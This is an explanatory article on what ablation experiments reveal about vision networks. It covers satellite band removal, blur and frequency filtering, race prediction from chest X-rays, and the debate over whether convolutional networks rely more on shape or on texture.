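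Besides colour, the composite detectors differ from the first one in their smaller version of YOLOv5, corrected images and lack of hue variation. Any improvement could come from one of these changes or from the added fine structure.

### Removing bands from satellite images

A network with several informative channels may still rely almost entirely on one. In *Automatic detection of Ellerman bombs using Deep Learning*, Soler Poquet, Díaz Baso and colleagues (2025) used a convolutional network to find Ellerman bombs, which are small, brief brightenings low in the Sun's atmosphere. The network received solar images at wavelengths of 1600, 1700, 171 and 304 Å. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.76. Shuffling the 1600 Å values among all the pixels cut the score to 0.21, while shuffling the 1700 Å values cut it only to 0.67.

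Marking every pixel above a certain brightness in the 1700 Å channel gave an F1 score of 0.75, almost as good as the network's, so the channel does contain useful information. Soler Poquet and colleagues suggest that the network relied on 1600 Å and gained little more from 1700 Å. They had used the brightness in both channels to help define the correct answers, which favours both the network and the simple brightness rule.

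A useful channel can look unimportant when it is removed if another channel contains much the same information. *From Bands to Depth* (Roy Chowdhury, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning about its test of a network that estimates the depth of shallow water from satellite images. The test replaced one colour band at a time with its average value. The typical error grew by 0.82 metres without green, 0.53 metres without blue and 0.22 metres without red.

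*Illusion of Explainability* (Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such results can guide the choice of bands. The paper's network labels each pixel of French farmland with one of seven crops. For each location, it receives 38 to 61 satellite images taken on different dates, each with ten bands from blue to short-wave infrared.

Training the network twice with the same code, settings and random seed produced two different networks, A and B, because of small differences in the graphics processor's calculations. Their scores were almost equal, at 0.9131 and 0.9137. This score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a crop, divided by the total area they cover, and averaged over the crops.

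For each network, Tahiliani and colleagues added the bands to an empty input in many random orders and ranked them by how much each raised the probability of the correct crop on average. They then removed bands from the trained networks' inputs, starting with the most important. The probability of the correct crop fell faster than when they removed bands in random order, so the rankings described what the networks used.

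The advantage over a random order depended on what replaced the missing bands. With zeros, network B's average probability over the whole sequence of removals was 0.171 lower than with a random order. The gap was 0.118 with each band's average value and 0.074 with the same band from another location. Zeros are the least natural replacement, so part of the larger gap probably reflects the network's response to unfamiliar images.

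Next, they trained new networks from scratch on only five of the ten bands. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| Bands used for training | Ranking from network A | Ranking from network B |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.889 | 0.905 |
| Bottom five | 0.905 | 0.898 |

With all ten bands, the score was 0.911. Using A's top five bands gave a worse result than using the bands it ranked lowest, but B's top five gave a better result than its lowest-ranked bands. The two top fives differ by one band. Someone who had trained only one of these equally accurate networks could not have known whether its ranking would help.

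The differences are small because the bands overlap so much. Tahiliani and colleagues measured the overlap with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between the bands. Five identical bands have eigenvalues of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a ratio of 1. Five uncorrelated bands have five eigenvalues of 1, which gives a ratio of 5. The 252 possible sets of five bands all fell between 1.35 and 2.62, so even the most varied set contained the equivalent of fewer than three independent bands. Some variety still matters, because networks trained on one band alone, the lowest in A's ranking, scored only 0.803.

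The task also matters. With 18 crops instead of seven, every five-band set tested scored 0.026 to 0.032 lower than all ten bands. The top five bands scored slightly higher than the bottom five, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Stained cells

Microscope channels can overlap less, because each may show a different stain. *Unbiased identification of cell identity in dense mixed neural cultures* describes a network that identifies cell types from four-channel images. Its performance was at most 85% with any single channel, and no combination of two or three channels matched all four.

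Swapping channels can also put two cues in conflict. *Bioimage analysis for multiplexed FUCCI acquisitions powered by deep learning* concerns a pair of fluorescent markers whose relative brightness shows where a cell is in its division cycle. A nucleus that is bright in the first channel and dark in the second is in the early phase, G1. Swapping the channels reverses this pattern but leaves the shape of the nucleus unchanged. The results suggest that the network's predictions mostly followed the markers.

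Accuracy fell most for nuclei in the later phases, when a cell copies its DNA and divides. The researchers take this as a sign that the network also used shape, though using shape might be expected to reduce the swap's effect on those nuclei. Another network in the same study provides better evidence that shape or texture can help. It did not use the markers' brightness, yet it identified both the early and the later phases more accurately than the conventional method, which relies on that brightness.

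## What do blur and frequency filters reveal?

Frequency filters remove detail of a chosen size from an image. A low-pass filter, such as blur, removes fine detail, which is whatever changes over short distances, and a high-pass filter removes whatever changes over long ones. Experimenters use these filters to find out whether a network needs fine detail, but fine detail includes several different cues, and the filters can't separate them.

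### Spatial frequency

The spatial frequency of an image made up only of soft light and dark stripes is the number of stripe pairs that fit across it. If seven pairs fit across an image 224 pixels wide, the frequency is 7 cycles per image and each pair is 32 pixels wide. Any photograph is a sum of many such patterns with different spacings, angles and strengths, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each it contains. Gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, consist mainly of low frequencies, while fur, grass and camera noise contain much more of the high ones.

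Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it flattens narrow stripes more than wide ones. It multiplies the strength of each pattern by

exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

where p is the width of one stripe pair in pixels. With σ = 2, a pattern keeps 93% of its strength if its pairs are 32 pixels wide, 73% at 16 pixels, 29% at 8 and less than 1% at 4. Subtracting the blurred image from the original gives a simple high-pass filter. Evenly lit areas become zero, which leaves thin lines along the outlines and the fine grain of surfaces.

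Many researchers get a harder cut-off by applying the Fourier transform, setting every frequency above a limit to zero and converting the result back into an image. The limit is exact, but the filter adds faint ripples beside sharp edges.

The width p is the only property of a pattern that affects how much the blur weakens it. A zebra's stripes, a bird's legs and the gap between two fingers fade together if they are equally narrow, although the first is a texture and the other two belong to an object's shape. Sharp edges are even harder to assign to one kind of filter, because they contain both low and high frequencies. A row of black and white bars, for example, is proportional to

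sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x + …

A low-pass filter that keeps only the first term leaves the bars in place but makes them fade smoothly into each other. A high-pass filter that removes only the first term leaves an abrupt change at every edge. Outlines therefore survive in some form under both filters, which is a problem for researchers who use blur to measure how much a network relies on texture.

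### Losing accuracy to blur and getting it back

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tested VGG-16 on blurred ImageNet photographs. To imitate an out-of-focus camera, they replaced each pixel with the average of the pixels in a disk around it. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right category is among the network's five best guesses, fell from 90.9% on sharp images to 81.5% with a disk radius of 4 pixels and 61.0% with a radius of 8.

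They considered three explanations. The blurred images might lack the necessary information, the network's design might be unable to use it, or the network might not have been trained on blurred images. To decide between them, they fine-tuned the network by training it for three more passes through the ImageNet training set, with a mixture of sharp and blurred images. They also fine-tuned a second copy only on images with the heaviest blur. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent.

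| Test images | Original network | Fine-tuned on sharp and blurred | Fine-tuned only on heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Out of focus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Out of focus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 |
| Sideways motion, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 |

Fine-tuning on the mixture recovered 26 of the 30 points that the original network had lost under heavy blur, with almost no loss on sharp images. A network of this design can evidently learn to handle blur, and the blurred images still contain nearly all the information needed for the task.

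The last column is the best evidence of how much unfamiliar images can lower accuracy. The network fine-tuned only on heavy blur classified 88.4% of the blurred photographs correctly but 16.1% of the sharp ones. A sharp photograph contains at least as much information as its blurred copy, so lost information cannot explain this drop. A drop from sharp to blurred photographs is therefore not enough to show that blur removes the information needed to recognise an object.

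Two further results support this reading. Vasiljevic and colleagues enlarged the images given to the original network, so that the shorter side measured 512 pixels instead of 256. Accuracy on sharp images hardly changed, but under heavy blur it fell from 61.0% to 22.5%. Enlarging a blurred photograph removes no detail, but it spreads the blur over more input pixels. They also sharpened blurred images with a program that was given the exact form of the blur. On a subset of the photographs, this raised the original network's accuracy from 61.6% to 87.0% without changing its weights. The blur had weakened the fine detail without erasing it, although the program also relied on general assumptions about what photographs look like.

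These results don't show how far the original network relied on fine detail. It may have used fur and feathers on sharp images and then learned during fine-tuning to use something else. The fine-tuned network's early layers still responded differently to sharp and blurred versions of an example image, but its last convolutional layers responded fairly similarly to both. The original network's responses differed in every layer the researchers compared.

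Blur does more lasting damage when the task is to mark an object's exact outline. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested a network that assigns every pixel to an object or to the background, and scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true areas. Heavy blur cut the score from 70.0% to 23.1%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%. Within four pixels of a boundary, the score fell from 55.5% to 13.2%, and fine-tuning raised it to 30.5%. Blur smears the boundary, so it probably destroys some of the information the task requires. The fine-tuning dataset was also smaller than the original training dataset, which may have limited the network's recovery.

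*Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* (2023) cites four other studies in which even small or moderate blur lowered the accuracy of networks trained only on clear images.

### Changes that people barely notice

Heavy blur also makes recognition harder for people. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, wanted alterations that leave an object just as recognisable to people. Fourier filters suit this because low frequencies account for most of the variation in a natural photograph. Average power falls to about a quarter each time the frequency doubles, so removing the highest frequencies changes how the picture looks fairly little.

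They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. The first lacks all frequencies more than 11 steps from the centre of the frequency grid. The second lacks the same randomly chosen tenth of the frequencies in every image. They trained a separate 200-layer ResNet on each version and tested each network on every version. The accuracies are in percent.

| Trained on | Original images | High frequencies removed | Random tenth removed |
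|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 94.8 | 76.6 | 88.7 |
| High frequencies removed | 93.7 | 92.9 | 82.9 |
| Random tenth removed | 93.5 | 65.8 | 94.1 |
| All three | 94.6 | 92.8 | 93.7 |

The network trained on original images lost 18 points of accuracy when tested on images without high frequencies. A network trained without high frequencies scored 92.9%, so the task can be done almost as well without them. Jo and Bengio conclude that networks learn superficial statistical patterns in the dataset rather than abstract concepts such as "horse". A 92-layer network gave similar results, so extra depth did not help much.

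The second row makes reliance on fine detail a more likely explanation than general unfamiliarity. The network trained without high frequencies still performed well on images that contained them, so unfamiliar detail does not seem to have disrupted it much, at least with so mild a filter. However, filtering also adds ripples to the images, and only the second network had learned to handle them in training. Telling the two explanations apart would require images with the ripples but no loss of detail.

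Jo and Bengio's broader conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a network could represent a horse quite abstractly and still detect its parts with filters that need sharp detail. They also offer only example images as evidence that the objects stay recognisable, without measuring how accurately people identify them.

Their results for photographs of house numbers show that the effect of filtering depends heavily on the task. The filter was far stricter, with a limit of 4.25 steps instead of 11, but accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 91.7%. Digits are large and simple, so a network can probably read them from coarse structure.

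High frequencies alone can even determine a network's answer. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Wang, Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts. In eight examples, a ResNet-18 correctly classified both the original and the high-frequency part, which people can hardly make out. It misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples show that it exists but not that it is common. When they split images with a different mathematical method that also separates dominant structure from small residues, they found far fewer such cases. They infer that the network was using more than random noise.

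Wang and colleagues then trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of each image and tested them on unfiltered images. Training on low frequencies gave 62–77% accuracy, depending on the cut-off. Training on high frequencies gave 9–20%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, even though these networks correctly classified 94–99% of their training images. They conclude that the relation between low frequencies and labels carries over to new images much better than the relation between high frequencies and labels.

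But the networks trained on high frequencies were tested on photographs that were new and also contained large bright and dark areas, which their training images had lacked. Testing them on only the high-frequency part of new photographs would have avoided this distribution shift and measured how useful high frequencies are.

Wang and colleagues also tracked two networks during training, one with correct labels and one with randomly shuffled labels. With correct labels, the network classified about 40% of strongly low-pass-filtered training images correctly after its first pass through the data. With shuffled labels, it matched hardly any of these filtered images to their labels at any point in training, although it eventually memorised the unfiltered images. Networks apparently use coarse structure early in training when it predicts the label, but rely on details that the filter removes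 when they have to memorise arbitrary labels.

In object detection, removing high frequencies from 5,000 photographs lowered a detector's mean average precision from 35.6% to 27.5%, while removing low frequencies lowered it to 10.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that high frequencies may matter especially for small objects, but they give no results by object size. In 1,684 of the photographs, however, the detector recognised some objects better without high frequencies, often for no reason the researchers could see.

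### Greyscale and blur at the same time

A recent test on video models shows how hard it is to interpret two alterations made together. In *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) asked ten models what happened in 1,560 short clips, when it happened and where in the picture. In one condition, which they call "ablated", they turned every frame grey and blurred it. When the questions were worded in terms of physics, eight of the ten models scored higher on the altered clips than on the originals. The ratio of the two scores ranged from 0.93 to 1.30.

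This design cannot tell us whether the loss of colour or the loss of detail was responsible. Suppose a model's score rises from 50 to 55. Greyscale might have added 10 points and blur taken away 5, or the reverse. Each might also have had no effect alone and helped only in combination. To separate these cases, an experimenter needs four versions of every clip: original, grey, blurred, and both. The interaction between the changes is then

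(both − original) − (grey − original) − (blurred − original)

which is zero if the two effects simply add up.

The gains also do not show that the models work better without colour and detail. Osmanli and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated in clips on which a model had originally done badly, where the alteration may have removed distractions or made the time of the event easier to guess. They treat the results as "diagnostics, not causal explanations". The gains are also harder to interpret because of the scoring rule, which averages −log(1 − s + ε) over the three parts of the answer, where s is the score for one part and ε is a tiny constant. This value becomes very large as s approaches 1, so a few more perfect answers about what happened can outweigh many small losses in locating it.

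### Predicting race from chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough use of frequency filters in medicine in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained convolutional networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, treating race as a social category rather than a biological one. The networks' ability to do this was surprising because radiologists generally believe that race is almost impossible to identify from an X-ray.

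They scored the networks by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the label "Black", this curve plots the share of Black patients whom the network labels correctly against the share of other patients whom it wrongly labels Black, as the threshold for the label moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that a random Black patient gets a higher score than a random patient from the other groups, which is the same kind of ranking probability that Sourget and colleagues used. If two Black patients score 0.9 and 0.6 and two others score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

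The networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays from American hospitals, and 0.91 to 0.98 when the researchers tested each network on the other two collections. The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did this.

Differences in age, sex, disease and body build could not account for how well the networks predicted race, though a network might still use body shape or disease as one cue among many. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, lists of diagnosed diseases reached at most 0.61, and a combination of all four factors reached 0.65. The image networks also worked about equally well for patients of different ages and for patients without any abnormal finding. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing a dataset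 often means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

Next, they altered the images. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), describes which networks were trained on the altered images and which were only tested on them. The table gives the preprint's results for one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR. Some rows cover all three groups and others only one, so small differences between rows mean little. On unaltered images, the network used for most of these tests had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94.

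| Alteration | Trained on altered images? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixels dimmed, to hide bone density | Yes | 0.96 |
| Reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | Yes | 0.95–0.96 |
| Reduced to 4 × 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| One band of frequencies removed | Yes | 0.82–0.91 |
| Only one narrow band of frequencies kept | Yes | 0.75–0.87 |
| One ninth of the image removed | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
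| Lungs removed | No | 0.85–0.87 |
| Only lungs kept | No | 0.68–0.74 |
| Region that most influenced the network masked | No | 0.79–0.88 |
| Random noise added | No | 0.64–0.72 |
| Blurred | No | 0.59–0.64 |

(For the last three rows, the preprint's text gives higher figures than its tables, which are the source here.)

The researchers also trained networks on images with either the high or the low frequencies removed. With a low-pass filter, performance dropped markedly only when the circle of remaining frequencies had shrunk to a diameter of about 10. That leaves patterns with at most five cycles across a 224-pixel-wide image, or ten if the number is a radius, as stated in one caption. With a high-pass filter, performance stayed high until the removed circle had a diameter of about 100. By then, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays.

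Training networks on altered images can show what information is still available. Here it remained in coarse structure, in fine grain, and in most parts of the picture. Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image was usually enough for almost the same performance as the whole. This slightly overstates their results, since the three top squares gave AUCs of 0.87 to 0.88, the middle row about 0.81, and the bottom row 0.60 to 0.75. With an AUC of 0.88, the network puts 12% of pairs in the wrong order, twice as many as with 0.94.

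The tests without retraining come closer to showing what the original network used, but unfamiliar images may have lowered those scores. For example, a network trained on sharp X-rays did little better than chance on blurred ones, while networks trained on low-pass-filtered images did well until almost no detail was left. This comparison is rough because the two filters were not identical, but the pattern is the same as with the blurred photographs.

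These results showed that the networks did not need a marker in one corner of the film, bone brightness, very fine detail or any single band of frequencies. But the researchers could not identify a feature that the networks did rely on. Since removing any one part made so little difference, the cue had to be either highly redundant or a property of the image as a whole.

### How the X-rays were taken

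Later work points to the way hospitals take and process the images. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient usually stands and the beam passes from back to front (the PA view). Patients too ill to stand are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and the beam passes from front to back (the AP view). If hospitals use the two views at different rates for different groups, the view becomes a cue to race.

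*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes visual attributes associated with a network's predictions of race. For example, the network predicted a lower probability that the patient was Black when the collarbones appeared higher in the image. A panel of experts hypothesized that this might reflect the X-ray view, because collarbones tend to appear higher in portable AP images. In the abstract *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) named confounders, meaning other factors associated with race, as the link between the X-ray and the prediction.

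*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the technical settings affect the prediction and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease more often in some groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) also lists the view among the major contributors. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the networks' success largely to such non-biological factors.

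Brightness may also be part of the cue. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the cue lies in the number of pixels at each brightness level rather than in the body's structure. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites evidence that race can be identified from these counts alone, without the pixels' positions.

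Filters and patches could fail to isolate such a cue. Suppose a machine's settings turn each brightness value I into cI + b, where c is the contrast and b a constant shift. This multiplies the image's Fourier transform by c at every frequency, while b changes only the average brightness. A high-pass filter therefore removes b but leaves c in all the remaining frequencies, and a low-pass filter or a patch keeps both. If c differs between groups on average, a network trained on any one band or patch may still detect the difference. A single global setting could thus produce results that look as if race were "everywhere" in the image, though this does not prove that contrast is the cue.

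Gichoya and colleagues used ablations to find which regions and frequencies of the image held the information. The view and the exposure are not confined to any one region or frequency band, so testing their effect requires changing the settings or comparing only images taken in the same way. The researchers partly did this by training networks on X-rays from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment. Their results held up, which they took as evidence against an explanation based on local imaging practice. But one hospital can still X-ray some patients standing and others in bed, and if many hospitals share that practice, the cue will also work on images from elsewhere. The later studies make it likely that acquisition is part of the explanation, but they do not establish that it accounts for all of an AUC of 0.98.

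In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a network trained to detect disease had also encoded race. They froze its filters and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity. This linear probe reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86, so the network had encoded information about race without being trained to do so. However, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* points out that a network that can identify race does not necessarily use it for a diagnosis.

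Some indirect evidence suggests that diagnostic networks do. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024), which Everyday AI republished, describes a comparison of many diagnostic models in which those that predicted demographic traits most accurately also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups. The researchers suggest the models may use demographic shortcuts. But the same pattern could arise if the models responded to the view or the exposure, which would help them predict race and also distort their diagnoses.

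## Do networks rely more on shape or on texture?

Researchers long assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by shape. A 2018 study concluded that the networks favour texture, a 2025 study concluded that they rely mainly on shape, and a July 2026 study concluded that they depend more on texture. The results conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because the studies altered images differently and did not all measure the same thing.

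### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried removing texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings. Four networks recognised these much less often than people did. But the networks had never trained on such pictures, so distribution shift could explain the result. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images in which shape and texture matched different categories.

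The experiment used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another. The source pictures were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories. The elephant texture was a close-up of an elephant's skin. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. All four networks classified every one of these pictures correctly. Combining them gave 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In 1,200 of these, the shape and the texture came from different categories. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons.

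The score is

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where N(shape) counts the answers that name the shape's category and N(texture) those that name the texture's. Other answers don't count. A network that names the shape 150 times, the texture 450 times and something else 600 times has a shape bias of 25%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

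The researchers also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design does not force it to prefer texture. This network also put the right category among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, whereas a normally trained ResNet-50 did so for only 16.4% of the repainted images. The comparison somewhat favors the network trained on repainted images, because that network started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet.

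### Preference and reliance

Images with conflicting cues measure which cue a network prefers, which is different from how much it relies on each. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points if the texture matches and 2 points if the shape matches, and chooses the category with the most points. It classifies a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, by 3 points to 2, so its shape bias is 0%. For an ordinary cat, "cat" gets 5 points. Removing the texture leaves 2 points and removing the shape leaves 3, and "cat" still wins in both cases. The network prefers texture whenever the cues conflict, but it relies on neither cue, because either one alone is enough to identify the cat.

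Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 using both an event-camera teacher and ordinary labels. Its shape bias was 0.38, compared with 0.21 for the standard network. They too describe this as a shift in preference towards shape, which need not mean that the network relies less on texture.

The measured preference also depends on how the experimenter builds the images. Style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers a larger area. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that shape bias rose substantially in several models, including vision transformers, as the background gradually faded to white, and reached 70–80% on a fully white background. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues had filled silhouettes with texture on a white background, and found a weaker texture bias than with style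 transfer. They considered those images harder to interpret because a filled silhouette does not cleanly separate shape from texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues raised the same objection about the background, and two more. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of outline, as the crowd of bottles does. The icons that people clicked on were outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

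They measured reliance instead, using two alterations for each property. They disrupted shape with patch shuffle and patch rotation, which turns each square without moving it. They altered colour with greyscale and channel shuffle. They reduced texture with Gaussian blur and the bilateral filter, which also averages neighbouring pixels but gives less weight to those with a very different colour. The filter therefore smooths fur or gravel but mostly preserves the sharp border between a dog and the sky.

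The researchers measured how much texture remained in the altered images using local variance and high-frequency energy, and how much shape remained using edge similarity and gradient correlation. Bilateral filtering reduced the two texture measures to 0.55 and 0.49 of their original values, and the two shape measures to 0.74 and 0.86. Blur removed more texture but also more shape, so the researchers used the bilateral filter for their main results.

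The experiment tested networks and 20 people on 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose its category from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives relative accuracy. Patch shuffle breaks the global shape with a 3 × 3 grid and the local shape with a 6 × 6 grid.

| | Global shape broken | Local shape broken | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
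|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. They add that better training can greatly reduce this reliance, because on images with shuffled squares, a ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy with basic training and 62% with a modern recipe. However, that recipe includes pasting rectangles from one training image into another and erasing random rectangles, which may improve accuracy on shuffled squares without making the network rely less on local shape.

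The scoring rule also exaggerates the drop a little, because it counts an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 0.36 of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle and ConvNeXt V2 kept 0.75.

### Seams and easy photographs

Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of the artificial edges that patch shuffle creates by copying only the seams, two pixels wide, from a shuffled image onto the intact original.

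| Relative accuracy | Seams only, 4 × 4 | Shuffled, 4 × 4 | Seams only, 8 × 8 | Shuffled, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

The researchers point out that shuffling does more damage than seams alone, so the seams cannot explain the whole effect, but they can explain a lot of it. On the 8 × 8 grid, the seams accounted for 46 of the 93 percentage points that the basic ResNet-50 lost to shuffling, but only 9 of the 65 that ConvNeXt V2 lost. (The seams also interrupt some real contours, so part of this loss reflects damage to shape.) A fragile network can therefore look more dependent on local shape than it is.

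The choice of photographs also affects the results. Most were those that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence, with a few added for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. This probably explains why the basic ResNet-50 had the highest original accuracy of the twelve networks tested, although several of the others are more accurate on ImageNet as a whole. A photograph that a network classifies very confidently is likely to contain several cues to the same class, so the network can still classify it correctly when one cue is removed.

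Results for ImageNet's full set of 1,000 categories support this suspicion for texture. A ResNet-50's average relative accuracy on the full set was 0.62 with texture smoothed, compared with 0.80 on the selected photographs, and 0.24 with local shape broken, compared with 0.28. The finer categories may account for some of the difference, since telling two breeds of dog apart requires more detail than telling a dog from a truck. Patch shuffle still reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of the categories. The exceptions included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which look much the same after shuffling.

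Burgert and colleagues also removed two properties at once, using a pretrained ResNet-50 on five everyday datasets. The network did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and lost almost all its accuracy when only colour remained. Its higher accuracy with shape than with texture therefore does not seem to depend on colour compensating for missing texture. But the "shape only" images were made using only the bilateral filter and greyscale conversion. Since the filter leaves roughly half of the measured texture in place, the network may still have been using some texture.

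### Where texture ends and shape begins

Part of the dispute is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and they accept that it may contain small shapes. Their crowd of bottles counts as texture even though every bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count an object's parts as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks would therefore count as using texture in Geirhos and colleagues' mixed images, but local shape in Burgert and colleagues' shuffled ones.

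Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, disturbed the arrangement of parts without cutting through them. They trained networks whose final units each respond to a limited window of the image, between 11 and 227 pixels wide. They then froze each network and passed its outputs to a second network that could combine information from distant places in the image. Scrambling the positions of these outputs does not alter the image, so it creates no seams.

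Scrambling images at test time reduced accuracy most on hand-drawn sketches and least on photographs of animals, with ImageNet in between. Within ImageNet, categories kept between 5% and 91% of their F1 score for the network with the smallest window. Zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed were among the least affected, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. A single figure for a network's reliance on shape averages over these differences.

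Even on sketches, widening the window beyond 47 pixels helped only slightly. A window of that size covers about 4% of the picture, which suggests that networks use the arrangement of features to build up parts of intermediate size and make little use of the whole outline. The patch shuffle results also fit this explanation. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after a 3 × 3 shuffle and 28% after a 6 × 6 shuffle. The squares of the 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, so some parts 47 pixels across survive whole, although the seams cut through most of them. The 37-pixel squares of the 6 × 6 grid are too small to contain any part of that size.

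On this reading, both earlier studies were partly right. ResNet-50 depends little on how the large pieces of an object fit together, as Geirhos and colleagues had argued, but heavily on local structure, much of which is too large and irregular to be surface texture in the narrow sense.

### Cells and satellites

The balance between shape and texture changes again outside everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from random weights on five medical and five satellite datasets and compared the results with those for everyday images, correcting for guessing.

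Removing colour reduced accuracy more on medical images than on images from the other two domains. This makes sense because stains and skin tones often help identify the disease. The one exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already greyscale. On satellite images, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy substantially in all five datasets, while shuffling did less damage than on everyday photographs. A field or a housing estate has no identifying outline, and from above it looks much the same after the squares of the image are rearranged.

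Training history shifted the pattern but did not reverse it. Networks pretrained on ImageNet before training on satellite images lost up to 20% less accuracy than those without this pretraining when texture or colour was missing, and up to 7% more when shape was broken. The cue a network relies on most therefore depends on the images it learned from, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed bias built into convolution.

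### Faults in the mixed images

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to name both the shape and the texture in each of the images with conflicting cues. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed with one another less about texture. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may answer by shape in this test partly because they cannot tell what the texture is.

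Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises either shape or texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, as does one that names them in 80% and 20%. A high shape bias can therefore be misleading about how well a network recognises shapes. Kihara and colleagues' adversarially trained network had the highest shape bias of their networks, at 0.57, but recognised fewer sketches than the standard network.

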